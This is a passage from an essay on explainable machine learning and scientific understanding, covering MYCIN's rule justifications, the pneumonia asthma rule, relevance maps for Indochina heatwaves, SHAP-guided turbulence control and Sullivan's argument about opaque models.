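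Some rules, such as "If the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant", need little justification. Where a rule does rest on a cause, Clancey saw two difficulties with adding more rules to spell out the causal steps, such as one linking tetracycline to bones and another linking bones to teeth. The first is that there is no natural place to stop, because each new step invites another "why", and the tetracycline explanation soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. In practice people stop when they reach something familiar, such as not wanting black teeth. The second is that a program that reasoned through every causal step would often get stuck, because doctors can't observe many of the steps in a patient and just assume that they occurred.

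Clancey found that physicians, too, very often couldn't explain rules they believed and followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. Some helpful explanations were false. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Research has since discredited that explanation, but the students could use the rule just as well.

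Ten years later Clancey had come to see a justification as a "design rationale" that people revise as circumstances change, rather than an objective record of why a rule is true. That seems partly right for tetracycline, since the importance of avoiding black teeth relative to a quick cure depends on the patient and the purpose, although the fact that the drug blackens teeth doesn't depend on them.

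### XPLAIN and the cost of keeping the reasons

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) starts from the idea that if the reasons behind a program existed when people wrote it, somebody could have recorded them. Swartout compares an expert program to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

His test case was a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to try the program and answered their questions himself. When one of them asked why it recommended temporarily lowering the dose, he replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. A program can lower the dose before surgery without containing that fact, just as MYCIN could withhold tetracycline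 without containing the medical reason for it.

Swartout's solution was to have a second program write the advice program and keep a record of how it did so. It drew on two bodies of knowledge:

- The *domain model* held facts. Digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, for instance, and so does a low level of potassium in the blood. The two together can set off a dangerous rhythm.
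- The *domain principles* held methods, such as reducing the dose of a drug when the patient has a condition that adds to one of the drug's dangers.

The automatic programmer could combine the method with the facts to produce an instruction to reduce the dose when potassium is low. When a user asked why, XPLAIN went back through the record and reported the danger to the heart's rhythm.

This took a good deal of work. Swartout couldn't add the reasons to the finished digitalis program, so he had to rebuild major portions of it from general goals. Somebody also had to write down medical facts that the program didn't need for calculating a dose. But people could then change the facts without touching the methods, and most of the methods for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would work for other drugs. When Clancey's group reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they also spent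 many hours with the original authors finding out what the rules were for.

XPLAIN's justifications were only as good as its facts. If someone had entered a false claim about potassium, it would have produced a clear, well-organised justification based on it. The method also works only when there are reasons to record. For a model fitted to data, a complete record of the training would explain much of why the model behaves as it does, but it would contain no medical reasons.

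Language models can now write medical reasons on request, so nobody has to enter them one at a time. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose this use in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*. They argue that someone who has to act on a recommended change of dose needs to know why it makes clinical sense, and a list of SHAP scores won't provide that. They interviewed six nursing staff and six AI experts to work out what such a system should do. Where appropriate, they would prioritize explanations that are plausible in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm, and they acknowledge the problem of keeping the explanations faithful and medically valid. This approach could work well for the tetracycline rule, because the reason is in the textbooks. It is riskier for a rule that a computer has found in data, because a language model may produce a reason that sounds right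 even if the rule has no good medical reason behind it.

### The asthma rule

In the 1990s a project based at the University of Pittsburgh looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers described each patient by 46 features, including age, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models ranged from logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, to a neural network with about 600 settings.

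One of the eight was a rule learner. Its rules looked like MYCIN's, but a computer had derived them from the records. For example, one rule predicted survival if the patient was under 23 and had a blood oxygen reading above 47.5. Anyone could read a single rule, though each version of the model used between 90 and 427 of them.

All eight models did well, with error rates within one percentage point of one another. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. In an earlier paper, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues tuned the rule learner to meet the clinicians' stricter target of about 1%. That version rated 1,521 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died.

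The rule that made the project famous appears in neither paper. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, described it two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), written with Lou and other new colleagues. The paper reports that the rule learner had found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious extra danger in pneumonia. The paper's explanation is that hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died.

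This is very plausible, but Caruana and colleagues don't report a test of it, and the 46 features include no record of who went to intensive care. Caruana adds in the slides of a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, that people with asthma often seek treatment sooner. If intensive care saved these patients, sending them home would be very dangerous, but it would be somewhat less so if they did better partly because they arrived with a milder illness. The data can't show how much less dangerous, because everyone in the dataset was in hospital.

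Being able to read the rule was still very useful. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as at greater risk than a random survivor. Despite the neural network's higher score, the researchers decided against using it on patients. It had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and they could have corrected that, but they didn't know what else it had learned. Logistic regression had also learned the pattern, which they could fix by changing one weight.

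Caruana and colleagues then trained a more flexible readable model on the same 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate term for each feature and for ten pairs of features:

risk score = baseline + sum of the feature terms + sum of the pair terms

probability of death = 1/(1 + e^(−risk score))

A doctor can look at each term as a graph and redraw it if it seems wrong. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method that combines many decision trees. The model learned the asthma pattern again and also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. According to the AAAS abstract of Caruana's talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the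 old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern as well. Nobody had noticed because the rule learner happened not to produce a rule about it.

Caruana and colleagues could see every graph but often couldn't explain its shape. The risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. They wonder whether retirement changed people's health insurance or their willingness to see a doctor, and whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently. The later jump could also be an artefact of the model. They state that their models rest on correlation and leave it to human experts to work out the causes.

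### An invented hospital

Made-up numbers show how the asthma pattern can arise and what harm it can do. Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they don't get intensive care, and 5% die if they do. Among pneumonia patients without asthma, 10% die. The hospital's records cover 1,000 patients with asthma, all of whom went to intensive care, and 9,000 patients without asthma.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
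|---|---|---|
| Patients in the records | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Deaths in the records | 50 (5%) | 900 (10%) |
| Risk the model learns | 5% | 10% |
| Risk without intensive care | 20% | 10% |

A logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds of death, and here it gives asthma a weight of

ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.10/0.90) ≈ −0.75

The model is reliable as long as the hospital keeps treating patients the same way. In a held-out set of the hospital's records, 5% of the asthma patients would have died, as the model predicted. An attribution showing that asthma lowered the score would be faithful.

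Now the hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit, and sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, including all the patients with asthma. Of the next 1,000 asthma patients, 200 die instead of 50. If the hospital then retrains the model on the new records alone, it will learn that asthma is dangerous. The hospital will put these patients back in intensive care, their death rate will fall to 5%, and the next retraining will bring back the original mistake.

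This can happen even if some asthma patients don't receive intensive care. If a share *s* of them receive it, their recorded death rate is 20% − 15% × *s*, which is below 10% when *s* is more than two thirds.

Deleting the asthma term only partly repairs the model. Patients with asthma would then get a predicted risk of about 10%, so the hospital would admit them under the 8% rule, but the prediction would still be only half the 20% risk they would face at home. The correct weight for this decision is ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.10/0.90), or about +0.81. Calculating it requires the 20% figure, which can't be estimated from the records because every patient with asthma in them received intensive care.

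This problem is often called confounding by treatment, because the effect of the treatment gets mixed up with the effect of the illness. Unlike a barometer, which has no influence on storms, asthma does lead to fewer deaths in this hospital, because doctors give patients who have it better care. The model's predictions mislead because the hospital uses them to decide whom to send home, and patients sent home no longer get that care.

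### Whether a prediction model needs a reason

Van Royen and colleagues (2025) reply to such worries in *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare*. They argue that prediction models were never meant to answer causal questions. On this view, a figure of 5% for patients with asthma is correct, and anyone who takes it to mean that asthma protects people has misread it. Explaining the model could even encourage people to read causes into its weights.

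This is a good reply for some uses. An insurer who wants to know how many pneumonia patients will die under present care should use the 5%, and correcting it would make the forecast worse. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The Pittsburgh project, however, wanted to help doctors choose between hospital and home. That choice depends on what would happen to a patient at home, which is a causal question even if nobody calls the model causal. Cooper and colleagues state their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had listed the same assumption as a limitation of their study. It probably fails for patients with asthma, and no test on hospital records could have shown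 that.

Cooper and colleagues suggest a trial in which randomly chosen doctors get the model's advice and others don't. They also planned to use data on patients treated at home. A trial is the best evidence that a model helps on the whole, but it can miss harm to a small group. Defenders of black boxes may therefore be wrong to answer that a trial would find the problem without any explanation. In the invented hospital, the overall death rate could fall despite the extra 150 deaths among asthma patients if the model's advice helped the other 9,000 enough. People who had read the asthma rule would know to check that group, and might refuse to start the trial until someone changed the rule.

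Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argues that an explanation added to a black box afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, people could use the explanation instead. She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. The pneumonia results support her on this, since the readable model of 2015 did slightly better than random forests and about as well as the neural networks of the 1990s.

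Her argument is about knowing what a model computes so that people can check and correct it. She does not claim that the relationships in a readable model are causes, or that reading them explains why they hold. Designers can build in what they already know, for example by requiring that risk never falls with age, but that knowledge has to come from outside the model.

For the same reason, a readable model helps less with discovery than with safety. People noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted something doctors already knew. Suppose the model had instead predicted a lower risk for patients with a high level of a blood protein that nobody had studied. The protein might protect the lungs, or it might cause a visible symptom that makes doctors act faster. The graph would look the same in both cases. To find out which was true, researchers would have to compare patients who had received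 the same care, or run an experiment.

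## Heatwaves in Indochina: relevance maps and the experts' explanation

In June 2024, Mengaldo first described a procedure for cases like the unfamiliar blood protein, in which a model relies on something experts did not expect. The following year, his group tried it on heatwaves in Indochina, the mainland peninsula of Southeast Asia.

The procedure starts with a model that predicts better than methods built on human theory. Researchers use an interpretability method to find which data the model relied on. Mengaldo calls the result, usually a relevance map, the "machine view". Experts then compare it with what they know, the "human view", and try to explain why those data should matter. If the two views agree, the experts learn nothing new, though they may trust the model more. If the views diverge, the experts' explanation is a hypothesis, and investigating it may lead to a discovery.

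In the 2025 version of his paper, Mengaldo sets three requirements for the machine view, which he considers necessary but not sufficient:

- *Accuracy.* The map must show the data the model really used. In other words, it must be faithful. He says that people tend to assume this and are frequently wrong.
- *Reproducibility.* The same task and the same samples must give the same map, at least statistically.
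- *Understandability.* The map must show features that experts can connect with existing knowledge.

The last requirement can conflict with the aim of the procedure. *Review of “Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science”* points out that new knowledge might not connect well with existing knowledge. Experts who insisted on a connection could discard a real discovery like Balmer's formula.

All three requirements concern the map, and none of them supports Mengaldo's separate assumption that the model is "causal". His essay in *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short essays on AI in science, turns this assumption into a fourth requirement. That is an improvement, because researchers have to check a requirement. But they can hardly check this one at the start. To confirm that a model had picked out the causes of heatwaves, they would need to know those causes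 already, and they were hoping to learn them from the model. The essay recommends interventions and experiments, so in practice scientists would do most of the work of establishing causes after the map, when they test the explanation.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that this work is unavoidable even in the ideal case. A reliability check tests whether a model's predictions match what happens, and a faithfulness check tests whether an explanation matches the model. Neither shows that the model works the way the phenomenon does; a storm model that relied on the brass barometer, for example, could pass both perfectly.

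### What the model learned about heatwaves

In *XAI4EXTREMES*, Wei, Bora and colleagues (2025) studied which conditions precede heatwaves in Indochina and whether climate change is altering those conditions. Mengaldo was the team's senior member. They used a daily reconstruction of the weather from 1959 to 2022 and looked only at the dry season, from February to May. A point on the map had a hot spell when its daily maximum temperature was in the top tenth for the time of year for at least three days in a row. A heatwave began when an unusually large number of points in Indochina were having hot spells at once.

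Their dataset had 720 samples, with five ordinary days for every heatwave. They picked the ordinary days at random but kept them at least a week away from the start of any heatwave, which made the task easier than daily forecasting. For each sample, the model took maps of 23 weather variables from the previous seven days as input and predicted whether a heatwave was about to begin. The model was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

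They then computed attributions with four methods and kept integrated gradients, which did best in their tests of accuracy, though its maps could still be wrong. They drew maps only for heatwaves that the model predicted correctly.

The temperature at a pressure of 200 hectopascals, 11 to 12 kilometres up, stood out among the 23 variables. It was one of the most important, and its average relevance rose over the decades, both over India and the Indian Ocean and over the islands of Southeast Asia and part of the Pacific. The temperature near the ground had also risen strongly in the weeks before heatwaves, but its relevance showed no such trend.

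Wei and colleagues suggest that a warm layer high in the atmosphere can stop air from rising, because air rises when it is warmer than the air around it. Air then sinks, fewer clouds form, and more sunshine reaches the ground and heats it. They think climate change may have strengthened this process, and they conclude that the temperature at 200 hectopascals "is becoming a key precursor" of heatwaves in Indochina.

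### How much the maps can support

The model's accuracy was between 86% and 94%, depending on the period, but always answering "no heatwave" would be right 83% of the time. The share of heatwaves that the model predicted is more informative. Wei and colleagues report this share as a percentage for each of five periods, and the numbers of heatwaves can be calculated from their figures.

| Period | Heatwaves | Predicted by the model | Share predicted |
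|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1972 | 21 | 11 | 52% |
| 1972–1984 | 31 | 11 | 35% |
| 1984–1997 | 26 | 15 | 58% |
| 1997–2010 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| 2010–2022 | 24 | 16 | 67% |

The model had learned something, since it gave only two false alarms in 600 ordinary days and did best in the last period, which Wei and colleagues had reserved for testing. But with 24 heatwaves, the standard error of its 67% hit rate is about 10 percentage points. Wei and colleagues write that the performance could be significantly improved, and two other networks they were trying each caught 17 of the 24, with a few more false alarms. The maps came too early by Mengaldo's own rule that a model should outperform existing methods before anyone interprets it.

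The model predicted 62 of the 120 heatwaves, so the maps leave out nearly half of them. There is a good reason to leave out the misses, since a map for a missed heatwave would show what led the model to predict no heatwave. But suppose that 62 of the heatwaves began under unusually warm upper air and the other 58 began after weeks of drought had dried out the soil. A model that could recognise only the first kind would predict those 62, and every map would highlight the upper air. The maps would be faithful to the model, but anyone who took them as a guide to heatwaves in general would miss the importance of the soil.

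The upward trend is also weaker evidence than it looks. It is based on 9 to 16 heatwaves per period, and all the maps came from one trained model with the same settings for 1960 and 2020, so only the weather differed. In a linear model, an attribution depends on how far a value is from its average, so it can rise just because the value has drifted upwards.

For example, suppose a linear model adds 0.1 to its heatwave score for each degree that the upper air is above its long-term average. Suppose also that in every decade the upper air is one degree warmer before a heatwave than on ordinary days, while the whole climate warms by a degree.

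| | Upper air, relative to average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Early decades, ordinary day | −0.5 degrees | −0.05 |
| Early decades, before a heatwave | +0.5 degrees | 0.05 |
| Recent decades, ordinary day | +0.5 degrees | 0.05 |
| Recent decades, before a heatwave | +1.5 degrees | 0.15 |

The attribution before heatwaves has tripled, but warm upper air is no better a sign of a heatwave than before, because the difference between heatwaves and ordinary days has stayed at 0.1.

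Wei and colleagues removed the long-term warming trend from the temperatures when they decided which days counted as heatwaves. The strong temperature rise they report near the ground suggests that the maps they compared still contained that trend. They could answer that warming alone can't be enough, because the ground temperature also rose but didn't gain relevance. That is a fair point, but a variable the model gives little weight would show no trend in relevance however much it warmed. Drawing the same maps for ordinary days in each period would help to settle this. If the relevance of the upper air had risen on those days as well, its rise would be weak evidence about heatwaves.

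Even if the trend is real, the temperature of the upper air, at 200 hectopascals, might be a good sign of a heatwave without helping to produce one. In an El Niño year, unusually warm water in the Pacific heats the air throughout the tropics, including the upper air, and also tends to bring hot, dry weather to mainland Southeast Asia. Researchers could test whether the upper air contributes by warming it alone in a climate simulation, leaving the sea unchanged, and seeing whether the clouds thinned and the ground heated up. Wei and colleagues did not test their mechanism, and they list whether the patterns are causal as one of the problems still to be solved.

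### The same heatwaves, explained by ChatGPT

The 2025 version of Mengaldo's paper contains a thought experiment about a similar task. He treats the Transformer as causal for illustration and uses ChatGPT in place of the meteorologist. ChatGPT wrote that the network relied mainly on rising temperatures near the ground, less on high pressure and water vapour, and hardly at all on rainfall, and that the last two days counted most. It added that all this fitted the known precursors of heatwaves in Indochina, so the outcome in Mengaldo's diagram is "nothing new".

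That verdict is reasonable, but ChatGPT hadn't answered a why question. Apart from the remark about known precursors, it had only described the map. Hot weather often lasts for several days, so a model can predict heatwaves fairly well from temperatures that are already rising, and ChatGPT's explanation goes no further than this. Wei and colleagues at least proposed a way that the upper air affects the clouds. Mengaldo himself says that the example shows the limits of relying on explanations written by generative AI.

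The two exercises also point to different variables, although they concern the same region and use the same type of network. One reason may be that Wei and colleagues were looking for changes over the decades. Another may be the choice of inputs, since a map can highlight only variables the model was given. Mengaldo asks whether his maps would change if he used other variables or a larger region. If they would, the machine view depends partly on decisions people made before training.

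### Which "why" the experts answer

The referee's main objection is that comparing the two views can't reveal "why the machine deemed those data important". People or ChatGPT can offer only a hypothesis about the reason, which scientists must still verify in the usual way. The referee adds that Mengaldo's why question, as worded, is really the how question he had set aside.

The first of these points is correct, and the heatwave study illustrates it. The explanation about clouds and sunshine describes the atmosphere, and it could be true even if the model used the upper air for another reason, perhaps as a sign of El Niño. To find out why training produced a model that relies on the upper air, researchers would have to look at the training data. They could check how much warmer the upper air was before heatwaves than before ordinary days, which Wei and colleagues did in part by averaging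 the weather maps for each period. They could also remove the variable and train the model again. If the new model predicted just as many heatwaves, the other 22 variables must have contained the same information, and the original model's reliance on the upper air might be as accidental as using the brass barometer instead of the steel one.

The claim that the why question is really the how question seems less convincing. Someone who worked out every step by which the network turned the upper-air temperature into a prediction would still not know why warm upper air came before heatwaves in the records, or whether it causes them. But the referee is right that the wording is confusing, since the meteorologists' answer is about the weather.

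The procedure therefore yields a possible answer to the why question about the world. That is fine, because scientists can get a good hypothesis from anywhere. But the procedure's value then depends on whether relevance maps lead to better hypotheses than meteorologists would have thought of without them. Neither heatwave exercise tried to measure this. Researchers could do so by giving some experts the maps and others only the weather records, then counting how many of each group's hypotheses survived testing.

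### False knowledge and illusions of understanding

Mengaldo's diagram allowed for two outcomes, a discovery or nothing new. The referee pointed out that scientists could also come to believe something false. Mengaldo had warned about spurious patterns near the end of the paper, but the referee wanted to know how anyone would tell true new knowledge from false. The paper doesn't explain how to measure its three requirements, and the heatwave example presents the map and its explanation without checking whether the map meets those requirements.

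Mengaldo seems to have accepted much of this. His essay in the *AI4X Roadmap*, published four months after the paper went up for review, lists "false or misleading knowledge" as a possible outcome. He writes that people should not use an explanation if it is inaccurate or if different methods disagree about it, and that they often skip these checks.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised a related worry in *Nature* in 2024. They argued that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, and they described three illusions. Scientists may believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also believe the tools are objective, although people with particular views and purposes built them and chose the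 data.

Mengaldo says he shares these concerns, and he proposes explainable AI as a partial remedy because it keeps human reasoning involved. The referee suspects it could make all three illusions worse, and the heatwave study shows how that might happen. The story about clouds is clear and plausible, so a reader may feel the matter is settled and see no need for a simulation. Researchers can use the maps to form hypotheses only about the 23 variables. The maps also look like a neutral product of the data, though their content depends on how the researchers defined a heatwave and on their choice to omit the misses.

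In Mengaldo's defence, a model without an explanation would have given meteorologists nothing to examine. The claim about the upper air is specific enough that someone could disprove it if it were wrong. But neither he nor the referee offers evidence about what scientists do after seeing a relevance map, and their disagreement depends largely on that.

### A lead to follow, and an example from turbulence

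By 2026 Mengaldo was describing explanations more cautiously. He wrote a Perspective, an essay that argues for a position, with the fluid dynamicist Ricardo Vinuesa and the applied mathematician Steven Brunton. *Nature Communications* published it in August. The preprint, *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026), warns that explanations can create a false sense of understanding. It says the important question is whether a model has captured relationships that are "stable under intervention", which is close to Woodward's criterion.

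The National University of Singapore's *An explainable AI framework for scientific discovery and high-stakes applications* (2026), a news article about the Perspective, quotes Mengaldo as saying that "an explanation of the model is only a lead". Experiments, simulations and established science have to show whether the relationship it suggests exists in the physical world. The article also mentions an earlier study of his in which several explanation methods highlighted different parts of the same heart recording when explaining the same prediction by the same model. So researchers must first make sure that the lead comes from the model and not from the explanation method.

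The Perspective's best example of a lead that somebody followed up is about drag, the friction between a moving fluid and a surface. Close to a wall, small vortices in a turbulent flow create long streaks of slow and fast fluid. The streaks become unstable and break up, which creates new vortices, and the cycle repeats. Engineers can reduce drag by disturbing this cycle. In a standard method called opposition control, tiny jets in the wall blow or suck fluid to oppose the vertical motion just above them.

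In *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning*, Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for such jets in a computer simulation. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. One controller was rewarded for reducing drag, and two others for weakening structures that experts consider important, either the streaks or the bursts of fluid towards and away from the wall.

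Beneitez and colleagues based the last controller's reward on SHAP, an attribution method. They first trained a network to predict how the flow would look a moment later. They then used SHAP to work out how much each point in the flow mattered to the accuracy of that prediction, and rewarded the controller for making the total as small as possible. Computing SHAP values at every step would have taken too long, so they trained a second network to estimate them.

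They trained all the controllers in a small channel and tested them in a larger one, from 150 starting conditions. The net energy saving in the table is the drag reduction minus the power the jets use.

| What the controller learned to reduce | Drag reduction | Net energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 33.7% | 30.6% |
| Drag | 31.9% | 25.9% |
| Bursts towards and away from the wall | 26.9% | 26.4% |
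| Streaks | 20.9% | 18% |
| Nothing (opposition control) | 22.9% | 22.7% |

The controller based on SHAP also needed half as much power as the one trained on drag. When Beneitez and colleagues moved the controllers, without further training, to a more turbulent flow, it still led, but by only one percentage point (23.5% against 22.5%). In the flow over a flat plate, it reduced drag by 32%, compared with about 8% for the controller trained on drag and 15% for opposition control.

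The 1.8-point lead in the main test is small, but chance differences in starting conditions probably don't explain it. The standard deviation was 4.3 points for one controller and 5.5 for the other, so over 150 runs the lead is about three standard errors. However, Beneitez and colleagues trained several controllers for each reward and kept the best, so the test compares two individual controllers. Another round of training might have changed a gap of this size, though it would be less likely to overturn the result on the flat plate.

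Oddly, the controller trained to reduce drag reduced it less than the one trained on the SHAP reward. If the first controller's training had worked perfectly, no other controller could have reduced drag more, at least in the channel where it learned. But even there it reduced drag by 36.5%, compared with 37.4% for the SHAP-trained controller. Part of the explanation must therefore be that the SHAP reward was easier to learn from. Beneitez and colleagues compare it to reward shaping, or rewarding a learner for useful intermediate steps, as a trainer might reward a dog for approaching a hoop before it will jump through.

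They illustrate this with a toy problem. A program moves around a square and collects points, and the number of points at each spot forms a landscape with many small peaks. They trained 60 programs on the points themselves and 60 on a reward made from SHAP values. On average, the SHAP group collected more of the original points. The landscape is a mathematical formula with no vortices or causes in it, so a reward based on SHAP can beat a direct one without revealing any physical mechanism.

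This weakens but doesn't refute the Perspective's interpretation that reducing the mechanisms behind drag "tackles the root rather than the symptom". The streaks and the bursts also provided intermediate goals, and controllers trained on them did worse, so the attributions seem to have picked out better targets than the experts had. Beneitez and colleagues go further and argue that SHAP values reflect causes when a model has learned from detailed records of a flow changing over time. Order in time doesn't establish causation, because a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. Their better evidence is that the controller changed the flow and the drag went down, and the heatwave study had no comparable evidence.

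A follow-up by one of the team, *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* (Tonti and Vinuesa, 2026), suggests that the first attributions had not quite identified the causes of drag. It notes that the original network predicted the fluid's motion, so SHAP marked the regions that were informative about that motion. Other research had found that different regions matter for friction. Tonti and Vinuesa therefore computed SHAP values for networks that predict friction and pressure at the wall.

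With friction alone as the target, drag fell by 34.1%, about one percentage point more than in the researchers' rerun of the original method. Adding pressure brought the reduction to 34.4%, and the jets used much less power, equal to 0.4% of the original friction, compared with 3.0% for the original SHAP method and 5.9% for the controller trained on drag. Training a network to predict something else had changed the answer to the what question and made it more useful.

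The new controller also behaved in a way that people can describe: it acted gently, mostly where the pressure on the wall was close to zero, and it changed its action more slowly than the others, at a pace closer to the lifetime of the vortices. Its low power use makes sense, because the power needed to push fluid through a wall is mainly the pressure multiplied by the speed of the jet. It is less obvious why gentle action reduces drag as well as stronger action does. An engineer could test the description by writing a simple controller that follows it and seeing whether the power savings remain. If they did, the rule would be usable without the neural network, which no one has yet shown for the chess concepts that the grandmasters studied.

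Mengaldo doesn't claim to have reached his goal. He told the National University of Singapore that a milestone would be finding an unknown mechanism in a scientifically important problem, then showing by independent tests that it is a cause and not just a pattern in the data. The drag studies included real tests, but only in simulations, and fluid dynamicists had already described the cycle of streaks and vortices in the 1990s. The role of the upper air in Indochina's heatwaves might be closer to a new mechanism, but it still needs to be tested independently.

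## Skin cancer and sexual orientation: can an opaque model give understanding?

Nobody has yet found evidence outside the heatwave model that the upper air helps to cause heatwaves. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that gaps in evidence like this are the main obstacle to understanding the world using a neural network. A more common view is that the main obstacle is opacity, because people can't learn from a network why things happen if they can't follow how it gets from its input to its output. Sullivan defends her view by comparing networks that are about equally opaque, including one that detects skin cancer and one that supposedly infers people's sexual orientation from their faces.

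### Two opaque classifiers

In 2017, Esteva and colleagues reported that a network they had trained on photographs of healthy moles and of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, classified new photographs better than dermatologists. Most of the training photographs showed white skin, so the network is unreliable for other skin tones. Nobody can say in detail how it works. But doctors have extensive evidence linking the look of a mole to cancer, and they already use that evidence to decide which moles to biopsy. If the network flags a mole, a doctor can explain why moles that look like that are worth testing.

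Wang and Kosinski published the face classifier in 2018. They used photographs of white American men and women from dating websites, where users had stated their orientation. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, the model picked out the gay man 91% of the time. The figure for women was 83%.

Judging one person at a time is harder than choosing between two. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the best balanced cut-off would classify about five in six men correctly in each group. Among 1,000 men of whom 50 are gay, the model would then label about 41 of the gay men and about 163 of the straight men as gay.

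Wang and Kosinski also wanted to support the prenatal hormone theory. It attributes same-sex attraction to unusually low exposure to androgens (hormones such as testosterone) in male foetuses and unusually high exposure in female ones. The theory predicts that gay men and lesbians will have faces less typical of their sex. On this interpretation, the network had detected the effect of the hormones.

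A simpler explanation is that gay and straight users of a dating site may groom themselves differently and follow different conventions for profile pictures. Wang and Kosinski noted that the model used many features of this kind. Critics have also pointed to glasses and camera angle. A low camera makes the jaw look bigger and a high one makes the forehead look bigger, so a difference in camera angle could look like a difference in bone structure. Sullivan adds that some research counts against the hormone theory, and that openly gay people on dating sites may not represent gay people in general.

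### Sullivan's argument

Sullivan begins with a much simpler model. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling described a checkerboard with two kinds of coins. A coin stays if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if five are of the other kind but moves if six are. Even with this low threshold, the board ends up segregated.

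Schelling had given a *how-possibly explanation* of segregated cities, an account of how they could come about through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. A *how-actually explanation* would also need evidence that such preferences really drive people's moves, and researchers found limited evidence of this only in the early 1990s. Until then the model had high *link uncertainty*, Sullivan's term for a lack of outside evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon.

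Her argument about neural networks has roughly these steps:

1. Understanding a model is different from understanding a phenomenon with the model. Someone could know Schelling's rule perfectly and have no idea why a particular city is segregated.
2. People can understand a phenomenon with a model without knowing how the model carries out its steps. Schelling's result is the same with coins or a computer program, and a climate scientist needn't know how the computer multiplies.
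3. People would learn little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs, but they know more than that about neural networks. They know how they trained the network and for what task, and relevance maps give them a rough idea of the features it uses.
4. Some networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding. The ones with less link uncertainty provide more.
5. So what mainly limits understanding is link uncertainty and not opacity.

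For the fourth step, Sullivan adds a network called deep patient, which falls between the two classifiers. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained it on the records of over 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems. It was more accurate than competing models, but it had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers hypothesized that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, having had the test is little evidence of the disease. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Such decisions can be good signs of a disease, but they don't explain why anyone develops it.

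The comparison can show that outside evidence matters, but it can't rule out that opacity matters too, because all three networks are equally opaque. Suppose a gardener gives three plants the same small amount of water but different amounts of light, and the plant with the most light grows tallest. This shows that light matters, but more water might have helped all three.

The skin-cancer case also depends on the third step more than it may seem. Outside medical evidence about moles is useful only if the network responds to the mole. If doctors tend to photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, the network could learn to look for rulers instead. Sullivan expects relevance maps to expose such problems, as when a classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, the maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained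 without it, so they may not expose these problems reliably.

### A weak kind of understanding and a strong one

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in 2022 that Sullivan's thesis is true only of a weak kind of understanding. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, largely agree with them. This weak kind, *objectual understanding*, is a grasp of how things in a domain are connected, even if only by correlation. Learning that gay and straight men's dating photographs differ systematically gives a little of it. *Explanatory understanding* means knowing why something is so, and Räz and Beisbart think it requires something close to a how-actually explanation.

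They also doubt that a network is like Schelling's model or a subroutine for multiplying. A programmer can ignore how a computer calculates factorials because what it calculates has a short description, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Nobody has a short description of what makes an image a handwritten 7. A standard dataset of handwritten digits has 70,000 labelled images, each 28 pixels by 28. If every pixel is black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, so people have labelled only a minute fraction of them and don't know in advance how the network will classify the rest.

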